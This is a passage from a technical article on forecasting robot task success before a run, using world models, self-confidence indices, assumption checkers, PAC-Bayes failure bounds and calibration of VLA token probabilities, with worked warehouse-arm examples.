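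The world model is a recurrent variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates plausible next states from random numbers and a memory of the run so far. The random numbers make the simulated runs differ, and the memory keeps each run consistent. For example, if an arm's motors are weak in the first second, they are still weak in the tenth.

Because every simulation is a complete run, the same set of simulations can give probabilities for several outcomes. In one example, an arm had to push a ball to a target. The simulations gave "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds" and a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second. If its world model predicted force, the warehouse could likewise count the simulated runs in which the bin reaches the cart within 60 seconds and the force stays below 200 newtons.

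### How accurate the forecasts were

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines. In CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. In Pusher, an arm with two joints pushes a ball to a target. Some versions added random noise to the machine's actions, and one version of Pusher varied the arm's strength without including it in the state.

They compared the recurrent VAE with two simpler world models. One was a deterministic network, which always predicts the same future from the same starting state. The other drew each next state from a normal distribution but had no memory. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) for 1,000 forecasts per machine. A forecaster that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

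| Task | Recurrent VAE | Random, no memory | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

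The deterministic model can only forecast 0% or 100%, so its Brier score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong. On CartPole with noise it was wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

The recurrent VAE was the best of the three in every test, but its scores are hard to judge without the machines' success rates. If the Pusher arm succeeded in 90% of runs, for example, a constant forecast of 90% would score 0.09, almost the same as the VAE's 0.088. The calibration results are more reassuring, because the VAE's forecasts followed the observed frequencies fairly closely, while those of the model without memory were mostly near 0% or 100%.

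The test environments were also much simpler than a warehouse. The state was a list of 4 numbers for CartPole and 12 for Pusher, not a camera image. The policy was a planner that tried many action sequences in a separate model at every step and took the first action of the best one. The method would also work with a trained policy network, but the study didn't test one.

Forecasting a run of a policy that takes in camera images requires a world model that generates those images, and such models often get individual outcomes wrong. *WorldLine* (2026) gave several video models the first image of a run and its full sequence of actions, then used a vision-language model to judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded. With the best video model, this judgment was correct 74% of the time on average. The test was easier than a true forecast because the actions were already known.

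To forecast a single run, a world model must generate a run that ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls this "outcome preservation". A world model failed to preserve outcomes in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. When a basket was moved, the policy's success rate collapsed in the reference simulator, but the world model still predicted a high one.

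### Long runs and the model's own ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty affect a forecast. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and from hidden facts, such as a gust of wind or the weight inside a closed bin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the world model's training data, so more data can reduce it. The 2022 method covers only aleatoric uncertainty. If the training data contained no runs in dim light, all 100 simulated runs in dim light might succeed because the model made the same error each time.

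A common way to detect such gaps is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the survey *World Models* (2026) describes their disagreement as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) combined an ensemble with their earlier method. For each training run, they picked one member of the ensemble at random and subtracted its prediction from the actual outcome. They then trained a VAE to generate the remainder. A forecast adds a randomly generated remainder to one member's prediction. They aimed to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, which can happen when a single VAE treats its own errors as randomness in the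 world.

They tested the new method on 250 starts in each setting. On a version of Pusher with a time limit, it had a Brier score of 0.072 with plentiful training data and 0.061 with a tenth as much. The 2022 design scored 0.391 and 0.439 on the same tests, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Its good results on the original Pusher tasks didn't carry over to this version, although both used the same arm and ball. On a simulated drone with an unknown payload, the new method scored 0.190 with plentiful data but 0.245 with less, barely better than always answering 50%.

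Long runs are hard to forecast partly because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions instead of giving it the true state at every step. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested this by rebuilding a published world model of a four-legged robot, using ten 20-second recordings and holding out each one once for testing. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the model trained on true states had 5.9 times the error of the one trained on its own predictions, and it was worse on all ten recordings. But it was slightly more accurate at predicting a single step on short stretches, so single-step accuracy is a poor guide to which model can forecast a whole run.

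Singh also tested the uncertainty estimates of a follow-up model with an ensemble of five networks. The networks tended to disagree more on predictions with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but their disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. The true value should fall within one predicted standard deviation about 68% of the time, but did so only 4.6% of the time.

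One cause was that the program averaged the five networks' predictions after each step and fed the average back to all of them, so their differences never built up. When each network continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. Rescaling the estimates to match past errors corrected the one-standard-deviation figure but not the two-standard-deviation one, so the model's estimates of how often large errors occur were still wrong. The study covered one robot with one gait and did not forecast task success.

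Still, an error of this kind could badly distort a success forecast. If prediction errors were normally distributed, coverage of 4.6% would mean that their real spread was about 17 times the predicted one. If a world model predicted that the warehouse arm would put a bin down 2 centimetres inside the edge of the cart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, almost none of the simulated bins would cross the edge. With 17 times the spread, about 41% would.

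Developers who train policies inside a world model can avoid some of these errors by stopping each simulation early. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to training the world model itself, ending each simulated run when the model's uncertainty grows too large. A success forecast depends on how the run ends, so stopping early leaves some outcomes unknown. It would be reasonable to report them as unknown. If 70 of 100 simulated runs succeed, 10 fail and 20 stop early, the estimated success rate would be a range from 70% to 90%.

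A model can also forecast the final result without simulating the steps. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) uses past runs of a fixed policy to predict the distribution of its total reward from the current state. The user chooses a target range, and the method gives the probability that the total will fall within it. It corrects its probabilities with conformal prediction, which adjusts predictions according to their errors on runs kept out of training. For example, if totals fell below the model's 90% mark in only 80% of those runs, a raw probability of 90% becomes 80%. The corrected probabilities are guaranteed to be accurate on average over starting states, not for each one. For the warehouse arm, they could therefore be too high in dim light and too low in bright light.

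### Scoring runs by their margins

A success probability does not show how narrowly the simulated runs succeed or how badly they fail. Israelsen and colleagues include these margins in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework that rates a machine's competence on five factors. Outcome assessment is the factor that deals with predicted results.

The evaluator chooses an outcome z, such as the number of seconds left before a deadline, and a minimum acceptable value z\*. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting runs below it as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting runs above the minimum as zero. In the simplest version, the index is

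(UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

It ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, the average gain equals the average shortfall.

If eight of ten simulated deliveries finish 10 seconds early and two finish 30 seconds late, the probability of success is 80%. The UPM is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the LPM is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the index is (8 − 6)/(8 + 6), or about 0.14. If the two late runs finished even later, the index would fall but the probability would stay at 80%.

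| The two late runs | Success probability | UPM | LPM | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second late | 80% | 8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 30 seconds late | 80% | 8 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 90 seconds late | 80% | 8 | 18 | −0.38 |

The index is therefore not a probability, and Israelsen and colleagues warn against reading machine self-confidence as one. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) calculated a similar index from 100 simulations per task and reported it to users in words, with "fair" for values from −0.25 to 0.25. On that scale, the three rows of the table would be labelled "very good", "fair" and "bad". A user who saw only "fair" could not tell that the robot was on time in 80% of its simulated runs.

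If only success or failure matters, the evaluator can count runs instead of adding up margins. The index is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. A probability of 80% gives an index of 0.6. In this version, a reader can recover the probability from the index.

Another version ranks the possible outcomes. For the warehouse arm, the ranks could be 0 for an unsafe run, 1 for a safe failure and 2 for a safe success, with 2 as the minimum. An unsafe run then counts as a shortfall of two ranks and a safe failure as one. If simulations matched the arm's test results, with 94% safe successes, 5% safe failures and 1% unsafe runs, the index would be (0.94 − 0.07) / (0.94 + 0.07), or 0.86. If all the failures were safe, it would be 0.88. A safety engineer would probably want a bigger difference, which would require leaving gaps between the ranks. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment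 for Autonomous Agents* (2023) uses this ranked assessment before a task and repeats it if events during the task differ from the model's predictions.

The index also stays the same if every margin is ten times larger, so runs that are a few seconds early or late can get the same score as runs that are minutes early or late. It is exactly 1 whenever no simulated run falls short. A score of 1 from ten simulated runs is weak evidence that the policy will succeed, because even with a perfect world model, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 26%.

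### The other four factors

Outcome assessment assumes that the planner and the world model are adequate. Israelsen and colleagues use their doughnut truck example to show the problem. On a map with several escape routes, the truck had a good chance of escaping when the planner finished its calculations. When they stopped the planner too soon, the index was −1. That was a correct forecast for the unfinished plan, but someone who saw only the index might have blamed the map.

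A second factor, solver quality, is meant to identify such cases. It compares the planner's rewards in simulated runs with those of a trusted planner that uses more computing power. The trusted planner may be too slow to run before every trip, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict its results on new ones. A score of 1 means the two planners are about equally good, and 0 means the planner being assessed is much worse. Looking 9 steps ahead was enough on a map with 13 junctions. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead.

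Model and data validity concerns whether the machine's model fits what really happens. Statistical tests can compare the model with records of past runs, but no such records exist before the first run in a new place. Researchers have partly implemented this factor with a surprise index, which measures how unlikely the observed events are according to the model.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest ways to calculate the last two factors but have not implemented either. Alignment with user intent concerns whether the goals and rewards given to the machine match what the user wants. Historical performance would adjust the assessment using the machine's earlier tasks and those of similar machines.

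They also haven't settled on a way to combine the five factors, but suggest reporting either all of them or only the lowest. Reporting all five separately seems better to me, because a good outcome index means little if the model is poor, and the model can be sound even when the outcome index is poor.

### Building a forecast from single steps

Some robots follow a script of separate actions, such as driving to a table, picking up a part and putting it down. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, forecast the whole task from the robot's record on each action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and success conditions, which should hold when it ends. The robot records how often each action meets its success conditions when its preconditions hold. If every action must succeed, the probability that the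 whole task succeeds is

P(task) = P(action 1) × P(action 2) × … × P(action n).

The expected time for a task is the sum of its actions' expected times. Six actions that each succeed 99% of the time give a 94% chance of completing the task, and twenty give 82%. The robot can use this method for a task it has never attempted if it has practised each action. A forecast for fetching a large gear still applies if someone removes all the small gears, because the small gears are not among the preconditions.

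However, multiplying the success rates can mislead when a missed condition matters only later, or not at all. In one of Frasca and Scheutz's examples, a robot picks up a tray of parts, drives to a desk and puts the tray down. If the tray slips out of the gripper, the robot can still drive to the desk and fails only when it tries to put the tray down. The robot should also raise its arm after picking up the tray, but no later action in the script requires a raised arm. If the arm stays low, this is counted as a failure when the rates are multiplied, even though the robot may complete the task.

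Frasca and Scheutz therefore simulate the script many times and track which conditions hold after each action. But the algorithm in their paper stops at the first action that does not meet its success conditions, so it would need a change to handle either case.

They tested the method on a real robot that collected parts from tables in a small arena. The robot practised fetching each object 25 times and assembling a full tray 25 times. They then compared 15 simulated runs of each task with 15 real ones. For fetching a large gear, the simulated success rate was close to the real one, and picking up the gear was the most likely point of failure in both. Fifteen runs are a weak test, though, since the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 13 percentage points.

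On the full assembly task, the real robot also failed because its motion planner couldn't find a way for the arm to grasp the finished tray for delivery. None of the simulations had predicted this, since they can reproduce only failures that the records or the script allow for. More practice might have revealed the problem, but the robot could practise delivery only when the earlier steps had gone well, and even 25 successful deliveries in a row would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

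Multiplying average success rates also fails when the same condition affects several steps. Suppose the warehouse arm has to move ten bins in a row while the light stays the same. Its average success rate is 94% per bin, so multiplying gives 0.94¹⁰, or a 54% chance of moving all ten safely. But the arm succeeds with 98.1% of bins in bright light and 77.5% in dim light. If the bins are otherwise independent, the chance of moving all ten is 83% in bright light and 8% in dim light, so a manager who can see that the light is dim should use 8%. If the manager doesn't know the light, and four fifths of these jobs are done in bright light, the chance is 68%, not 54%.

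## Learning to predict failure from earlier runs

A world model forecasts a run by generating everything between its start and its end. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), tests show that such models can match the average results of particular policies, but not that they reliably predict single runs. A more direct method is to train a second program to estimate the probability of failure only from what is known at the start. Engineers run the frozen policy many times, record what they knew at the start of each run and whether it succeeded, and train the program on those records. Kim's formula for friction and mass and the light-based predictor for the warehouse arm are both predictors of this kind.

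This method needs no model of physics, and it can pick up patterns of failure that nobody understands. But it can use only what somebody recorded at the start, and it needs enough failures to learn from.

### Checking the robot's assumptions

A predictor can also use measurements of how well the assumptions behind a robot's design hold, instead of a raw camera image. In assumption-alignment tracking (AAT), engineers list these assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to measure how well each one holds. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a simulated robot that had to drive to its charger before a deadline. Some checkers tested whether the camera image had little noise, whether the charger was visible and whether there was a path to it. Others measured progress, such as average speed,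 and so became useful only once the robot was moving.

The checkers' results form a list of numbers. AAT finds the moments in past runs with the most similar lists, which are called the nearest neighbours. For each neighbour it calculates a ratio η, the time the robot actually still needed divided by the time its planner expected. The estimated total time for the new run is

t + (remaining time the planner expects) × η,

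where t is the time already used, which is zero at the start. Each neighbour gives one estimate, and closer neighbours usually get more weight. The probability of success is the share of the weight that belongs to neighbours whose estimates meet the deadline.

Suppose the warehouse arm had a planner that estimated 40 seconds for the task, and runs from the five most similar past starts took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times as long as planned. Multiplying 40 seconds by these ratios gives 40, 44, 48, 56 and 72 seconds. Four of the five meet the 60-second limit, so with equal weights the probability of success is 80%. If the start with the slowest run is also the most similar and has 40% of the weight, the probability is 60%.

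Cao and colleagues varied the driving robot's camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and drift. They ran it 41 times in each of four mazes, using two mazes for training and two for testing. Runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They also tested a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds, with 30 runs for training and 30 for testing. They changed the camera's settings in 20 runs of each set. A third robot moved through a simulated grid using partly wrong information about the grid.

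In the driving task, the predictions were better than chance even before the robot moved. Good predictions came later on the grid than in the other two tasks. On the grid, the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, while in the other two an overhead camera showed the whole scene. The information available at the start limits how accurate a prediction made then can be.

AAT can also predict wrongly in conditions outside its training data. In one run, the researchers made the wheels drift more than twice as strongly as in any training run, and the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the violated assumptions, but AAT kept predicting success for a long time.

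All three robots used hand-designed methods, so engineers could list the assumptions behind them. Even then, the driving robot needed more than 2,700 lines of code for checking and prediction, compared with about 1,100 for decision-making. Nobody has such a list for the warehouse arm's learned policy. Its developers could write checkers for the conditions in its training data, such as brightness and camera position, and use the average time of successful runs instead of a planner's time estimate. That seems workable, but these experiments didn't test it.

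### When to trust the forecast

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second predictor that estimates whether AAT's prediction is correct. It has four inputs:

- the average distance to the nearest neighbours, since a forecast based on dissimilar runs deserves less trust
- the probability AAT gives to the outcome it predicts
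- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

The second predictor is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The table compares it with AAT on the driving and block tasks. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and averaged the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

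| Predictor | Driving: AUROC | Driving: calibration error | Blocks: AUROC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAT | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| AAT with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second predictor | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

On the block task, AAT's AUROC of 0.774 measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second predictor's 0.948 measures how well it separates AAT's correct predictions from its mistakes. The two numbers therefore aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison would combine both predictors' outputs into one probability of success. For example, if AAT predicts failure and the second predictor gives that prediction a 90% chance of being correct, the probability of success is 10%. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for this combination. The second predictor may be unnecessary for calibration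 alone, because a standard recalibration of AAT also cut the error on the driving task to 0.7%.

The figures also combine all moments of the runs. Before a run, the elapsed time and the completed share are always zero, so only the first two inputs can differ between runs. With only two of the four inputs, the AUROC on the driving task ranged from 0.675 to 0.881, depending on the pair. It could be even lower at the start of a run.

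### A guarantee on the predictor's errors

Neither of these predictors comes with a limit on how often it will be wrong. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, prove one for neural networks that predict failure from camera images. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. The engineers choose a first distribution, the prior, without using the main training data. Training then shifts it towards predictors that make fewer errors. With confidence 1 − δ, the average error rate in new environments is at most

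training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

where N is the number of training environments and D measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. An error is either a failed run without an earlier alarm or a successful run with an alarm. The engineers don't need to see inside the policy, but the new environments must be independent draws from the same source as the training ones.

The network receives new images as the robot moves, so its prediction is not strictly a forecast made before the run. The theorem would also apply to a network that received only the first image, though that network would probably make more errors.

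Farid and colleagues tested the method on a drone that had to avoid obstacles and a robot arm that had to pick up mugs. They trained the predictors in simulation and then tried them on real hardware.

| Test | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on errors | Errors on hardware | Failures missed on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 12.8% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
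| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 15.4% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Arm, best policy | 12% | 8.7% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22% | 13.0% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 |

In simulation, the drone predictors made errors in 10.1% and 12.5% of new environments, which is fairly close to the bounds. The hardware results are roughly in line with the bounds, but there are too few of them to test the bounds. The guarantee also doesn't strictly extend to real mugs if the predictor was trained on simulated ones. The drone predictors caught all 11 failures, but their true miss rate could still be up to 24%.

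The bound is much less useful for a reliable policy. A predictor that always predicts success is wrong only when the policy fails, which for the warehouse arm is 6% of the time. With the arm's 200 runs and 95% confidence, the square-root term is at least 12.6 percentage points, even if D is zero. With the 10,000 environments that Farid and colleagues used for the drone's bound, it could be as low as 2 points. They write that their method can't yet handle policies that succeed 99.9% of the time well.

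Training a predictor to minimise total errors can also make it miss rare failures. Farid and colleagues give an example in which a run fails if the sum of a visible number and a hidden one exceeds a threshold. When 12.5% of runs fail, the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts failure, so it misses every one. More data doesn't help, because the problem is the training goal. The researchers therefore also put separate bounds on the share of failures missed and the share of successes that set off an alarm, and let the user choose how much weight each gets in training.

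### How much recent work predicts before the start

Many recent papers on failure prediction describe programs that work only once the robot is moving. In *HELM* (2026), "pre-execution" means before the next action, and the program estimates whether a failure will happen within five steps. *Pre-VLA* (2026) checks each short sequence of actions before the robot carries it out. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also predicts the type of failure, using the policy's internal activity during the run. All three could stop an arm about to drop a bin, but none was built to help a manager decide whether to send the robot.

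Some methods need the whole run. In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) divide the space around the robot into small cubes and score each one by how often the gripper passed through it in failed and successful runs. Tarantula, one of the 34 formulas they compare, comes from software testing. It takes the share of failed runs that entered the cube and divides it by the sum of that share and the share of successful runs that entered it. If half the failed runs and a tenth of the successful ones entered a cube, its score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

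On 96,000 simulated pick-up runs by four VLAs, the best formulas had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best of the older measures. These scores are for completed paths, which, like the recorded actions in a replay, contain clues to the outcome. If the robot planned its path in advance, the same map could score it before the run.

In *Pre-Manipulation Alignment Prediction with Parallel Deep State-Space and Transformer Models*, Kambara and Sugiura (2025) assume that a planned path is available before the run. Their network takes the gripper's whole planned path, the instruction and the camera image from just before the run, and estimates the probability that the three fit together. If the instruction is to put a bottle in a drawer and the path leads to a sponge, the network should predict a mismatch. Their dataset extends recordings of real robot runs. If the "planned" paths are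 the ones the robot actually followed, they also contain clues that wouldn't be available before a run.

Of these methods, only Kambara and Sugiura's is designed to make a prediction before the robot moves, and it requires a robot that plans its whole path in advance. Most VLAs choose only a short series of actions from each new image, so a forecast made before they run has to rely on the first observation, the instruction and anything else known about the conditions. General vision-language models can also judge a task from an image and an instruction, but in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested whether they decline tasks when they should, the best model did so in only 39.0% of cases.

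### Unfamiliar starts

Novelty detection measures how much the start of a run differs from the policy's training data, so it needs no recorded failures. One method computes the distance between a neural network's representation of the first image and its representations of the training images, much as predictive red teaming does with edited photographs. Another trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on the policy's training images. The autoencoder learns to rebuild similar images accurately, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images, called the reconstruction error, suggests an unusual start.

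Detecting an unusual start is not enough to predict whether a run will fail. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, succeeded in 57 of 100 normal runs and in 17 of 100 runs with part of the view blocked. A novelty detector that flagged every blocked view and no normal ones would have stopped the 17 blocked-view runs that were going to succeed and missed the 43 of 126 failures that happened with a normal view. Its AUROC for predicting success would have been 0.71.

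In the warehouse, a new poster behind the shelf could make the image unfamiliar without affecting the arm. An instruction can also be unfamiliar in a familiar scene. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), researchers gave six policies an empty instruction, and five of them still completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. A detector that checked only the camera image could not have detected that the instruction was missing.

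Novelty is probably more useful for judging how far to trust a forecast, which is how the second predictor for AAT uses it. On the block task, adding nearest-neighbour distance to the other three inputs raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.948, but also raised the calibration error from 1.6% to 2.6%.

### Too few failures

A reliable policy produces few failures to learn from, and the warehouse arm has only 12. The light-based predictor's AUROC of 0.79 therefore has a standard error of about 0.07, nearly all of it due to the small number of failures.

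Setting some failures aside for testing leaves even fewer for training. One remedy is to train on all runs but one, test on that one, and repeat for every run. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses this method to score its failure monitor. Because failures are often unsafe to produce, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its alarm threshold using successful runs only.

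Automation makes runs easier to collect. In *AutoEval* (2025), a trained classifier labels each run as a success or a failure, and a second policy resets the scene for the next run. The classifier's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If it labelled 2% of the warehouse arm's 188 successes as failures, about 4 successes would be mixed in with the 12 real failures, and about a quarter of the examples of failure would be wrong.

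Developers can also collect more failures by running the policy in difficult conditions. If they add runs in dim light and the predictor takes the light level into account, its estimates for each light level stay valid. But if they pick runs by outcome, they have to correct the estimates. Suppose they train a predictor on all 12 failures and only 12 of the 188 successes. They then have to multiply the predicted odds of failure by 12/188, which turns a predicted 50% chance of failure into 6%.

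### Labels that go out of date

Each recorded outcome comes from one version of the policy. Farid and colleagues saved three versions of their mug-grasping policy at different points in its training. The versions failed in about 12%, 22% and 47% of simulated runs, so a record of one version's failures would be a poor basis for predicting failures in the others. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each version.

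Suppose the warehouse's developers train the arm further on demonstrations in dim light. The old predictor would still predict a 77.5% chance of success there, even if the new version nearly always succeeded. The developers could check the estimate by repeating the 40 dim test runs with the new version. If it succeeded in at least 38, the old estimate would almost certainly be out of date, because a policy with a true success rate of 77.5% would do that well about 3 times in 1,000.

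An outdated predictor can also prevent the collection of data that would correct it. If the manager gives every run in dim light to a person because of the old estimate, the arm never produces the new results that would show it has improved. Assigning the arm a small random share of these runs would avoid this, provided that failures would do little damage and hurt no one.

### Learning the task instead of the run

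A predictor trained on several tasks can score well by recognising which task is being attempted. Suppose a policy attempts two tasks 100 times each and succeeds 95 times at one and 40 times at the other. A predictor that always outputs the task's average success rate has an AUROC of 0.81 over all 200 runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score. It would help a manager choose which task to give the robot, but not which runs of that task to hand to a person.

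*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a way to check whether a predictor can tell which runs of a software agent will fail, rather than just which tasks are hard. The researchers keep all runs of a task together when they split the data, so the predictor is never tested on a task it trained on, and they calculate the AUROC within each task. They also train predictors on shuffled outcomes. These predictors should do no better than chance, and if they do better, the test itself has an error.

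In robotics, *SAFE* (2025) likewise sets aside whole tasks for testing. Kanwal and colleagues found that their map of risky cubes was worse at separating successes from failures when they moved it from picking up objects to placing one object near another.

A predictor can also rely on recognition within a task. In the OpenVLA study, a small classifier trained on the policy's internal activity detected approaching failure with an AUROC of 0.972. But the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so part of that score may come from recognising the scene. A similar problem could arise in the warehouse if most of its dim runs took place in one aisle, because a predictor trained on camera images might learn the aisle's floor markings instead of the light. Testing the predictor in an aisle absent from its training data would show whether it had learned the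 markings.

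## Asking the policy or agent how confident it is

A predictor trained on earlier runs needs many of them, including failures. The system being assessed may provide an estimate that needs fewer runs. Many policies score each possible action before taking one, and an agent built on a language model can output a probability of success when prompted. Both are forms of introspective confidence, an estimate that comes from the system itself.

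### Where the estimate comes from

Some VLAs choose actions the way a language model chooses words. OpenVLA represents each movement with seven tokens, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper, and assigns a probability to every value a token could take. The usual confidence score is the average probability of the seven chosen tokens. If the warehouse arm's policy worked this way and assigned 95% to each motion token and 60% to the gripper token, the average would be 90%, the minimum 60% and the product 44%. An engineer could report any of these as the policy's confidence, but none is calculated from how often the policy has succeeded.

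Other policies, such as π0.5, turn random noise into a continuous movement and have no token probabilities. An engineer can instead run the policy many times on the same image and measure how much the movements vary. As with world models, disagreement within an ensemble can also indicate an unfamiliar situation. But an ensemble of five policies takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single policy, and all five can still output the same wrong action.

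A language-model agent can also read a task and state its chance of success, such as "70%". According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), current VLAs don't handle language well enough to do this, so stated probabilities are mostly an option for software agents.

### Confidence in the next action

Token probabilities measure how strongly a policy favours its next action, not how likely the run is to succeed. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give an example of a two-step task in which only the first action affects success. Expert demonstrators always get the first action right and choose the second at random. A policy that copies them perfectly succeeds every time, but its confidence at the second step is only 50%. Similarly, a policy can have low confidence when a robot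 moves with an empty gripper, because it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed.

The way a policy divides its range of movement into separate values can also lower its confidence. MolmoAct, another VLA, has 256 possible values for each action token, so neighbouring values produce almost the same movement. If two neighbours each have a probability of 50%, the policy's confidence looks low even though either value would work.

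A policy may also assign a high probability to its next action after the run has already failed, as Zollo and Zemel point out. The warehouse arm could drop a bin and then move towards the cart with 95% confidence, because that is what the demonstrators did at that stage.

### How well token probabilities predict success

In a study first published in July 2025 and later revised, Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four groups of LIBERO tasks. They also tested compressed versions of OpenVLA, for a total of 22 combinations of policy and task group, and ran each combination 500 times in simulation. They recorded the average token probability before the robot moved and calculated its calibration error using 12 equal bins.

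The table shows seven of the 22 combinations. I added the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the policy's success rate on that group of tasks.

| Policy and task group | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 6.0 points | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 points | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 points | 0.207 | 0.183 |
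| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 38.1 points | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 4.6 points | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 points | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 21.0 points | 0.090 | 0.038 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. UniVLA's calibration error on the Spatial tasks must be mostly underconfidence, because it succeeded 97.2% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

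A constant forecast equal to the policy's success rate had a better Brier score than the policy's raw confidence in all 22 combinations. The comparison favors the constant forecast, because nobody knows a policy's success rate until they have tested it, while token probabilities are available from the first run. But a warehouse that has already done 200 test runs would probably make less accurate forecasts if it replaced its measured 94% success rate with the policy's raw confidence.

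Zollo and Zemel tried two remedies. The first, a prompt ensemble, averaged the policy's confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, written by a language model, while the robot followed the original wording. OpenVLA's calibration error fell from 8.8 to 5.3 points on the Spatial tasks and from 15.1 to 11.6 on the Goal tasks. The other three policies' errors on the Spatial tasks changed by less than one point. Brier scores improved only slightly. OpenVLA's score on the Spatial tasks went from 0.150 to 0.145, still worse than the constant forecast's 0.142.

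The other remedy, action-wise Platt scaling, corrects each token's probability separately. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a single S-shaped curve from the average confidence to the observed results. But one part of an action can be much better calibrated than another, and the researchers found differences of up to a factor of two. They therefore fitted a curve for each of the seven tokens and averaged the results:

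confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(a × p + b),

where p is the probability of the chosen token, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a and b have their own values for each token. In some cases this lowered the calibration error by almost 20% compared with ordinary Platt scaling. The seven curves can have different slopes, so the method can also change the order of the estimates. Unlike the prompt ensemble, it requires runs with known outcomes. The researchers used a fifth of their runs to fit the curves and the rest to test them.

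All of these runs were in simulation, on tasks similar to those in the policies' training data. Calibration could be worse in a real warehouse with dim light.

### Results on other policies

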